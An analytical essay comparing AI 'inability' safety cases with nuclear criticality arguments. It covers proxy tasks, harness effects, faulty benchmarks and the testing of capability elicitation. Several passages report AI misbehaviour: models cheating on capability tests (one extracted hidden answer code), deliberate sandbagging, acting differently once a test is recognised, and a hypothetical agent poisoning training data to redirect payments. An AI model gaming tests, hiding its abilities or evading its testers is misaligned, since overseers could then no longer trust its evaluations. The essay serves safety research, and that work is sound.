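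An engineer can load a beam well beyond its intended use and reasonably infer that it will hold under normal loads, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. Software often has no comparable measure of stress, and a rare combination of inputs can make it fail without warning. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

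Tests must also resemble the conditions of use. A program may be reliable at one site and unreliable at another because the users at each site give it different work. Someone trying to cause harm may look for conditions that the testers did not try.

### When independent arguments help

There is always some chance that an argument is flawed, but a second argument can make it less likely that the conclusion has no sound support. Suppose two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the other figures from the earlier example stay the same, the total probability of harm falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion:

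10⁻⁹ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶) = 2 × 10⁻⁹

This improvement depends on the arguments having no common flaw. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake that would undermine both, the total probability is about one in ten million, 50 times higher than it would be without a common flaw. Adding a third argument that relies on the same assumption would hardly lower it.

Each argument must also support the whole conclusion by itself, since evidence for one premise cannot make up for a flaw in another. Ord and colleagues give the example of a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, in which Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argue that any black holes the collider made would quickly decay. If they did not decay, they would probably keep any electric charge they had. In that case, the collider's black holes would be harmless because similar ones made by cosmic rays are harmless. If black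 holes neither decayed nor kept a charge, either they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers the case in which the previous one fails, though all of them rely on some of the same physics.

People who work separately can still overlook the same problems. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs were difficult for every team. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each of two versions fails on a random half of those and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but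 they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

Repetition of a claim is even weaker evidence that it is correct. The lithium explanation of Castle Bravo appeared in internal Los Alamos documents and in popular histories, but Bates and Chadwick found that it did not hold up when recalculated. The check at Livermore was more useful because it used different programs, though these may have shared nuclear data or physical assumptions with the Los Alamos programs.

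The Oak Ridge measurements independently supported the atmospheric argument on its most uncertain quantity, the fusion rate of nitrogen, but they could not show that LA-602 had considered every way a reaction might spread. The 50-megaton Soviet test of 1961 was a broader check, because it would have revealed any way such a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, including one nobody had thought of. But this evidence became available only after someone had taken the risk.

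## How AI inability arguments are built and where they differ from criticality arguments

Nobody can calculate the skill required for a cyberattack or a biological weapon the way physicists can calculate a critical mass. A developer who claims that a model is too weak to cause such harm therefore has to derive the threshold for dangerous capability from a list of feared harms and use tests to bound the model's capability. Most later work on how to do this starts from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which describes four ways to argue that an AI model is safe. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.

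Their standard for inability covers any realistic setting, even unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

### From a feared harm to a test

The argument depends on a red team, a group of people who try to think and act as an attacker would. It has six steps:

1. The red team lists strategies by which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if the model had no restrictions, for example if anyone could download it. A strategy described in enough detail to say who acts and with what skill is a risk model.
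2. For each strategy, the red team designs proxy tasks. These are safe to test, and a model that cannot do them should be unable to carry out the strategy.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of people doing them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing throughout its deployment, even if it learns or people modify it.
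6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as real users and the model would be.

The strategies, the proxy tasks and the red team's skill support the threshold premise. The failures after fine-tuning support the bound if fine-tuning works as assumed, but Clymer and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand this well. The fifth step is the persistence premise. Considering the model without restrictions provides independence.

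A proxy task can rule out a harm only if the harm requires the ability that the task tests. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. In one example, a terrorist asks a chatbot for instructions for making a biological weapon, and the proxy task is to score above 50% on questions about developing one. A model that scores 45% fails the task, but it may have correctly answered the questions the terrorist was stuck on. In another, a model survives and copies itself on the internet by earning money, and the proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. A model that can't open the account might still earn money elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues offer these tasks only as examples, and a real safety case would need many more, each of which would have to meet the same condition.

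Failing an easy task is better evidence of inability than failing a hard one. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest testing models on easier versions of a dangerous task and on its component parts. If a model can do only the simplest versions, the margin of safety is the difference in difficulty between those and a real attack.

The developer needs this margin because the red team will miss things. In particular, it is unlikely to find the best scaffolding, the software that people build around a model to help it plan, use tools and check its work. A red team may have a few weeks to work on scaffolding that thousands of users may then spend years improving. The developer must therefore argue either that future improvements will be too small to use up the margin, or that someone will notice them in time to withdraw the model.

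Clymer and colleagues think capability tests can give strong assurance for weak models but rate them poorly for very powerful ones. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on the red team's list. Developers should therefore expect inability arguments to stop holding as their models improve.

### One branch of a cyber safety case

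In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. They divide broad claims into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support directly. The table follows one branch of the template from top to bottom, in simplified wording.

| Level | Claim | What the developer must also assume |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk | The developer has found every major area of risk, and the total is acceptable if each part is |
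| Area of risk | The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel |
| Type of attack | Conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk | The developer has chosen the right risk models, including the easiest |
| Risk model | The system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical national infrastructure | The proxy tasks and pass marks are adequate |
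| Proxy task | The system stays below the pass mark on exercises in finding software weaknesses | The test set-ups cover the ways an attacker might use the system |
| Test set-up | The system stays below the pass mark in, for example, an automated test that a person oversees | The testers brought out the system's full ability |
| Result | The system scored below the pass mark | Nobody made a serious error in running or interpreting the test |

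The technical non-expert might be a data analyst with several weeks to spare and up to $1,000 to spend. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. The exercises are "capture the flag" problems, in which the contestant must get into a computer system to find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to mark because the contestant either finds the string or does not.

The claim in the bottom row is only about a score. That score is evidence about the safety of a power grid only if the assumptions in the right-hand column hold. Goemans and colleagues propose supporting most of these assumptions with expert opinion, experiments and outside review, but they leave some supporting claims without evidence. The claim that every attack is either conventional or novel needs none, because it is true by definition. Others could be false, such as the claim that a proxy can be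 inadequate only in its choice of tasks or its pass marks, or the claim that a test can understate a system's ability only if the testing is poor or the system deliberately underperforms.

The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities to the claims. Six of the seven assumptions in the table could be false. If a reviewer were 95% sure of each of those six, and the assumptions were independent, she would be about 74% sure that all six held (0.95⁶).

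The template includes no inability claim for novel attacks. Developers can't test a system on attacks nobody has thought of, so under the template they monitor for such attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and keep an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues note that damage could occur faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to shut a product down. A safety case that follows this template therefore includes a claim about controls, even though it is titled an inability argument.

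### Why a list of risk models is weaker than a critical mass

Every criticality accident requires the multiplication factor, k, to reach 1, so an analyst can work out how much material an accident needs without listing all the ways it might happen. That threshold was still correct at the Columbia fuel plant, even though the bound on how much material could accumulate there was wrong.

No comparable condition applies to every way of causing harm with an AI model. The threshold is simply the lowest of the thresholds for the routes on the list:

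T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If the red team leaves out a route, the true threshold is the same as the calculated one or lower, so omissions never make the safety case more cautious. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) recommends consulting varied experts and updating the list regularly, but says there is no agreed procedure for ensuring it is complete. In cybersecurity, governments may keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may need their help to know what to test. Goemans and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about completeness may be the central difficulty for AI safety cases.

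One proposed shortcut for AI inability arguments is to make sure to test the easiest risk models. If a system cannot help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones. This resembles the use of the minimum critical mass in criticality arguments, but physicists can calculate which conditions most favour a chain reaction, whereas a developer has to judge which attacks are easiest.

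That judgement may be wrong because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. How much a model helps also depends on the user. Suppose a model writes attack code that works one time in five. A non-expert may be unable to tell which version works, while an expert could discard the four bad ones in minutes. A trial with non-experts would then show little uplift, even though the model would save an expert a lot of time. The template allows for more skilled attackers, up to well-resourced states, but a developer who tests only the easiest risk models has assumed that help for experts matters less.

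Developers could strengthen the threshold by looking for a step that every known route shares. For example, anyone who wants to use a biological weapon has to produce and handle the organism. If developers could show that a model cannot help with that step, it would matter less if their list of routes were incomplete. But they would still need to show that no route avoids the step, and that the model's help with other steps would not leave the attacker with more time and money for the shared one.

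### What can raise ability or lower the threshold

Several things can make a model more dangerous without changing the model itself, much as water or graphite can make a given mass of uranium more dangerous.

| Change | Nuclear counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| A more skilled person uses the model | Water mixes with the uranium | Published mass limits already assume the worst mixture with water. Testers cannot assume the best possible user, because they do not know what that person would do |
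| Someone adds tools or better scaffolding | Someone brings graphite into the store | Physicists can calculate the effect of graphite, but nobody can calculate the effect of software that does not exist yet |
| Someone runs many copies of the model | Someone brings in more batches | Masses always add up, whereas extra copies help a lot with some tasks and hardly at all with others |

Extra copies of a model are most useful when people can divide a task, for example by having each copy search a different file for a weakness. But if a task needs an insight that the model never has, all the copies will probably fail for the same reason.

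Many copies can also cause harm without any increase in skill. Suppose a fraudster writes 20 personalised emails a day, and one recipient in 2,000 gives away a password. He gets one password every 100 days. A model that writes 10,000 emails of the same quality each day would get him five a day. The template would not count this as uplift, because it defines uplift as raising an attacker to a higher level of skill. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for a way to account for the number of attacks as well as their sophistication.

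This is partly a problem of measurement. Ten grams of plutonium in a glovebox and ten grams in a drain make twenty grams, which can be compared directly with a critical mass. Scores for finding software weaknesses and for exploiting them cannot be added this way. Goemans and colleagues warn that the abilities may interact, in which case a combined score would misrepresent what the system can do in practice.

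Mass is also conserved, so if a laboratory's stock of plutonium rises from 10 grams to 450, the other 440 grams must have come from somewhere, and staff can check deliveries and transfers. A model's ability, by contrast, can rise when an outsider publishes a better way to prompt it. Clymer and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which people have a model write out its reasoning before answering. This substantially improved what existing models could do, and an inventory would not have recorded the change. Copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, also leaves the originals untouched, so theft does not reduce the stock as it does with plutonium.

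A company that builds a product on another developer's model may not know which model it is using. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the developer may update the model without notice. The company would then have tested a system it no longer runs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the 112 studies they reviewed connected safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment, which is when such changes happen.

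The missing common scale also makes a narrow margin hard to judge. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which introduces the cyber template, says that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. Doubts about whether the tests measure the right ability, or whether the threshold is in the right place, matter little when a model fails every test but a great deal when it nearly passes. Analysts at a nuclear plant can subtract a measured bias from the plant's limit, but nobody knows how many points to subtract from a score on hacking exercises.

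Authors also disagree about whether to state the acceptable risk as a number. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative standard instead, because they think nobody can yet evaluate such numbers reliably for advanced AI. A numerical target makes clear how much assurance the public is promised. But a few hundred hacking exercises could not establish a probability of one in ten million, so for now the qualitative standard describes the evidence more fairly.

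### Whether trained refusal is a limit or a control

Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests. Clymer and colleagues do not count refusal as inability, since a model that refuses to give instructions may still be able to give them. They class software that filters a model's inputs or outputs as a control. They treat resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to abandon its restrictions, as evidence of trustworthiness.

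Lee and colleagues divide claims about limited capability differently, into "control-based" and "intrinsic" ones. They call a limit control-based if a filter outside the model blocks a dangerous answer, and intrinsic if training has made the model itself refuse. They say an intrinsic limit makes unsafe actions "inherently infeasible".

The American nuclear rule bars an applicant from dismissing a hazard by relying on a feature that could credibly fail or that a change could defeat. An AI model's refusal of harmful requests is such a feature, because a jailbreak can defeat it and someone with access to the weights can try to remove it by fine-tuning. The rule also covers built-in features, such as the depth of a tray, so refusal is not exempt because it is part of the model. A developer who relies on refusal must therefore keep testing it, restrict fine-tuning and protect the weights.

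Lee and colleagues give an example of an intrinsic argument that makes two claims. The first is that the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, which would justify dismissing the hazard if it were true. The second is that safety training makes the system refuse forbidden requests in the scenarios tested. This does not support the first claim, because it is about how one version of the system behaved in particular tests.

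Lee and colleagues describe their categories as overlapping, and they expect developers to support claims of limited capability by inspecting the mechanism or trying to defeat it. They did not design the classification to decide which safeguards a developer may omit. Knowing where a limit comes from is still useful, because someone who steals the weights gets the model's refusal training, at least until they remove it, but not the company's filters. Refusal training is still a safeguard, though it may be more durable than the filters in a theft.

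They also count a lack of knowledge as intrinsic, for example when a system cannot retrieve or work out anything beyond an approved body of information. Clymer and colleagues instead class unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, as a control, because the developer has to keep checking that the model has not relearned it. The nuclear rule supports Clymer and colleagues' view, since a user might restore the missing knowledge by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt, and the model may be able to apply it.

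The argument of Clymer and colleagues mostly passes the nuclear test, but its persistence step can fail. They let a developer address later improvements by monitoring the model's abilities and withdrawing it if it becomes dangerous. As they acknowledge, this works only if nobody has stolen the weights. Security and the power to withdraw a model are controls, so a developer who depends on them has shown that the model is harmless now and that controls will manage the hazard later. To dismiss the hazard for the whole deployment, the developer would need a safety margin larger than any foreseeable improvement. This margin matters most for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

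Inability claims remain useful even when a safety case depends on controls. The AI Security Institute expects arguments about safeguards to rely on some inability claims. For example, a developer who uses filters to prevent misuse of a model would still need to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

### Inability that comes from lack of access

A model may have a dangerous skill but no means of using it. Balesni and colleagues consider this possibility for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their example is a model with superhuman persuasion skills that a company uses only as a classifier, sorting items into categories with no space to write out its reasoning. The model could not persuade anyone through its category labels. This argument would hold only for that use, and the company would need a new one before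 using the model as a chatbot.

Lee and colleagues class most limits of this kind as control-based, including blocked network access and a list of approved tools. That agrees with the nuclear rule, because somebody has to set up and maintain the restrictions. Lack of access can still be a good argument for safety, but it usually supports the claim that controls make the harm unlikely.

Inability arguments become weaker as AI systems become more autonomous. Balesni and colleagues warn that a highly autonomous system could gain access that its operator never intended to give it. In a plutonium store, by contrast, water may leak in or a worker may bring it in, but the plutonium cannot act to obtain it.

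In a worked example with invented results, an AI company uses an agent, a system that can carry out long tasks on its own, to prepare training data for other models. The agent can do work that would take an engineer six to eight hours, and it has no unrestricted internet access. One of its jobs is to prepare data for a model that turns invoices into spreadsheets. The worry is that the agent could replace some of the payment addresses in the data with the address of a digital wallet it created offline. Models trained on the data might then send customers' money to that wallet.

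In the example, the company simulates the deployment and instructs the agent to attempt this attack. The agent succeeds about half the time, so the company abandons the inability argument and turns to controls. The lack of internet access does not prevent the attack, because the harm passes through training data that the company intends to use. An argument from lack of access therefore has to cover the system's intended outputs as well as the connections the operator has blocked.

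### Narrow systems with fixed outputs

For some simple systems, the bound follows from the design and does not depend on testing. Balesni and colleagues mention GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. We know from its architecture and training data that it cannot process audio. Similarly, no prompt will make a small email filter that can output only "spam" or "not spam" write a phishing email, even without refusal training or an outside filter.

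This is about as close as an AI bound comes to a physical one, but a safety case that relies on it still has to establish several facts, including whether the limit belongs to the model or to the software around it. A company could ask a large language model whether an email is spam and discard everything except a yes or no. Users would see the same two answers that the small filter gives, but anyone with direct access to the model could use it to write phishing emails. The persuasive model in the example from Balesni and colleagues has the same weakness.

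A fixed set of outputs also limits how much each answer can convey, but not how much a user can learn from many answers. A system with m possible outputs conveys at most log₂ m bits per answer, so a yes-or-no system conveys at most one. But n yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, so 20 can pick out one item from about a million. If a yes-or-no system contained a lot of knowledge about weapons and users could choose their own questions, a patient user could learn a lot from it. The email filter is safer mainly because it has learned only to recognise spam.

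Even simple answers can be dangerous, depending on the subject. Suppose a drug company has a model that labels molecules "toxic" or "not toxic" so that chemists can avoid the toxic ones. Someone who wanted a poison could give it 100,000 candidate molecules and keep those it labelled toxic. If it labelled one in 1,000 toxic, that would leave 100 to investigate. The two fixed outputs rule out persuasion and written instructions, but not this use. Whether the model could cause harm would depend on how accurate it was and whether the person could make any of the molecules.

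The equipment connected to the system also matters. An email filter and a controller for a chemical plant valve might have identical software and the same two outputs, but a single wrong answer from the filter might hide an important message, while one from the controller could release toxic gas. An argument about the controller would have to show that neither valve position could cause a serious release, or it would depend on some other safeguard.

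It is harder to set limits on what a general-purpose model can do, even a weak one. Clymer and colleagues think GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they would still want a large margin because it is difficult to rule out that later additions, such as better scaffolding, could make a model dangerous. For the small email filter, an engineer can inspect the design, see who can send it inputs, and trace what its outputs control. The dismissal then holds as long as the company uses that filter. If the company replaces it with a large language model that gives the same two answers, the old argument no longer applies, even though users may notice no difference.

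## What a model's failure in a capability test shows

An inability argument needs an upper limit on what a model can do, but a test directly establishes only a lower limit. If a model breaks into a practice computer, it can do at least that much. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or a task that nobody could complete.

### From a lower limit to an upper one

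*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. For translation from French, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French dictionary is not, because it supplies the missing skill.

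A model has a skill if at least one prompt brings it out. Failed prompts alone cannot show that the skill is missing, because the next prompt might work. This definition leaves out skills that would appear only after a little further training. Those skills matter if outsiders can fine-tune the model, so a safety case for a model that anyone can download must assume an even higher upper limit on its capability.

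To turn a score into an upper limit, the developer has to add an allowance:

bound = test score + largest credible underestimate

Criticality analysts can measure the equivalent correction against critical experiments, but AI testers seldom have a model whose true ability they know. Much of the evidence about how much tests underestimate a model's ability therefore comes from tests that researchers later repeated with better software or found to be faulty.

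### The software around the model

On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests reasoning in AI systems, published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model. Both scores were for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games.

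A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and stores what it is allowed to retain. In the foundation's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories so the model doesn't have to manage them. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

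Neither score is a mistake. ARC Prize sensibly uses the plain Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms. But a safety case has to cover what people could do with the model and the best software available to them. A developer who had used 62.7% as the upper bound would have underestimated the model's score by 37 percentage points, out of a possible 37.3.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had found a similar gap for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to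 summarise long histories. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

The score compares the number of moves a player needs with the number people need, so a tripled score does not mean that the model solved three times as many games. Puzzle games also do not measure any dangerous skill, and a change of harness might matter less in a test of knowledge about viruses, for example. But the same model produced both scores, and it was already in public use when OpenAI published the higher one.

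OpenAI also had a good reason to look for the problem, because a low score made its product look bad. But a developer making an inability argument, such as that a model cannot help build a weapon, benefits from a low score and may not spend weeks investigating its cause.

### Faulty tasks

A model can also fail because the task is broken. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model has to repair a fault in a real program, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI chose the problems from a larger collection in 2024, after three experts independently reviewed each one to remove faulty problems.

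In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass:

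- In 35.5%, the hidden tests insisted on particular details of the code and rejected other repairs that worked. One set of tests required a function with a certain name, which the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The auditors looked only at problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty problems they found are 16.4% of the full 500. Even if all the others were sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the problems might score only about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so by then most of the remaining failures may have been due more to faults in the test than to limits of the models.

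The audit also found an error that makes models look stronger than they are. The problems come from public websites, and every leading model that OpenAI checked had been trained on at least some of them or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling a detail from the program's release notes. Such contamination would make an inability argument more cautious, but it may also hide faulty problems, since testers have little reason to suspect a problem that some model has solved.

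The same kind of fault in a test of dangerous skills could easily lead a developer to claim wrongly that a model lacks them. Suppose a developer sets 50 hacking exercises with a pass mark of 60%, and mistakes make 25 of them unsolvable. A model that solved all the others would score 50% and fail. Expert review alone was not enough for SWE-bench Verified, so the developer could have a skilled person complete each exercise under the same conditions before counting any model's failure on it.

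### How testers count cheating

Even when the tasks are sound, testers have to decide what counts as a success. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same harness. The model exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

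METR (2026) gives three estimates, depending on how it treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

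The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Someone making an inability argument would also need to use the upper end of the interval rather than its middle. The upper end is 40 hours, or a week's work, under the usual method. If METR discards the cheating attempts, it has no data for several of the longest tasks, and the upper end rises to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

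METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's skills in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion is reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

When a model cheats on a capability test, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as failure is therefore sensible for comparing models but unsafe for setting an upper limit on a model's capability. This scoring is least suitable in a safety case about cyberattacks, because finding and exploiting a bug in the test is close to the skill that the developer claims the model lacks. Testers could report such attempts separately, as evidence about that skill.

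### Experiments with skills that researchers have hidden

Elicitation is the attempt to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. To test how well it works, researchers need a model that has a known skill but does not normally show it. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

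The experiments covered writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning the model on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in others, so testers may not need a demonstration of every kind of problem.

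The method worked much less well when the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong. Performance then stayed below the hidden level, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Good demonstrations are harder to get for more capable models, and may not exist for a task that the model can do better than any available expert.

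In the other situation, testers have no demonstrations but can mark the answers. They can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden coding skill. It did badly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the model hardly ever produced a correct answer to strengthen. A tester who saw only that result might have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics.

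An artificially hidden skill may also be easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. In a small experiment, recovering the skill took two to four times as many examples when models had the password behaviour from the start of their training as when they acquired it later. The researchers had also trained the main models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover.

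In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested the idea again with larger models and harder tasks. In their main experiment, training on a single correct demonstration from the task in question again fully restored performance in both models that had a hidden skill. But training on other tasks did not reliably help when a model hid only one skill, and training a model not to refuse requests did not recover any hidden skill.

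Fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of honest models as well, in one case by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. A model that was hiding its skill at hacking exercises gained about 35 points, although the password revealed only 13 points of hidden performance. Such gains make it harder to tell which models are hiding something. They matter less in an inability argument, because an attacker who could fine-tune the model would get the same gain, whether the training uncovered an existing skill or taught a new one.

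The exception is a gain that comes from memorising the test. In one task the models played noughts and crosses against a program that always replied to the same moves in the same way. After seeing one successful game, a model could repeat it and score nearly 100%. Testers can avoid this by using different problems for training and scoring.

### Tools and computing time after release

Fine-tuning experiments of this kind test for capabilities the model already has. Greenblatt and colleagues state that they do not measure what a model could gain from tools, the software that turns it into an agent, or a very large amount of further training. A developer has to estimate those gains separately.

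Computing time is the easiest of these to study, because testers can vary it. ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra at six settings that control how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
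| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Testers often increase reasoning effort until the score stops rising, to avoid underestimating a model, but the resulting score shows at most what the model can do in one setup. With the Standard harness, the model scored 17.5% at low effort. The steps from low to maximum effort added 21.1, 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points, so the score appeared to be levelling off in the mid-60s. With the other harness, the same model scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort.

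A large budget does not show that testers have tried hard enough. With the Standard harness, the run with no reasoning cost more ($49,791) than the run with maximum reasoning ($26,098).

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, in which it could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle fights and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, not as a fair comparison with people, who had no such help. The combined performance is what matters for a safety case, since an attacker would also have a computer.

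GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with settings that OpenAI had already built, so a capability bound based on the low score was too low even on the day of the test. The margin has to cover both this error and any improvements that users invent later.

### Models that recognise a test

The discussion so far assumes that the model is trying to succeed, but a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only in tests, it would need some way to tell a test from real use, and there is growing evidence that models often can.

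In September 2025, Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of models that act covertly against their instructions. The study measured how often models mentioned in their written reasoning that someone might be testing them. In one of OpenAI's experimental training runs, which aimed only to improve the model's abilities, the rate rose from 2.0% in an early version to 20.6% in a late one, so awareness of tests can increase without anyone training for it.

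The study also found that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. OpenAI's model o3 took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being in a test. This result concerns a model's conduct rather than its apparent skill, but it shows that a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use because the model recognises the test. Apollo Research also observed some deliberate underperformance, in situations the researchers had designed so that underperforming would benefit the model. It did not think the models of 2025 were capable of the most worrying forms of scheming, and it noted that they often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly.

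Newer models seem better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations or work, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

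These scores may be too low. Different models responded best to different questions, and using one fixed set for all models lowered the measured ability by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions separately for each model. They measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would do so unprompted or act on the answer.

A model may also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones with scores above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a replication on 37 openly available models and warns that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. A low rate of written remarks about testing is therefore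 weak evidence that a model cannot recognize a test.

None of these studies shows that a model has concealed a dangerous skill from its developer in a real safety test. Recognising a test lowers a model's score only if the model also tries less hard, and most models presumably try to do well in tests because their training rewarded success. But if a model did hold back, repeating the test would not help, because the attempts would not be independent.

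Taylor and colleagues tested whether skilled people could detect such a model. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform. Another team, which did not know which they were, had 160 person-hours to examine the models by reading their answers, trying different prompts and looking at their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three models that had not been trained to underperform, and the only model it was confident should be released was one of the two that had.

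The testers' expectations contributed to these errors. The first team had padded one small, honest model to look larger, so the testers expected more from it and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they classified two of the five correctly. They did not have time to train any model on the hacking exercises. Later analysis showed that this training would probably have exposed the model they missed.

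Taylor and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the numbers, because the study involved one team of testers and ten models, including those in a practice round. The first team also trained its models specifically to fool testers, which would represent a dishonest developer better than an honest one. The testers could not reliably tell which models were holding back, but one correct demonstration removed the underperformance. An inability argument needs only the second result, because the developer has to know how much the model can do, not why it did badly before.

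### What further checks can add

Fine-tuning on the dangerous task, or on a very similar harmless one, is the most useful available check. It addresses both poor prompting and deliberate underperformance, and it gives the developer some idea of what an attacker with access to the weights could achieve. It is weakest where good demonstrations are scarce. It also cannot correct a faulty task or an unsuitable harness. For example, a harness that erases the model's memory after each move will do the same to the fine-tuned model.

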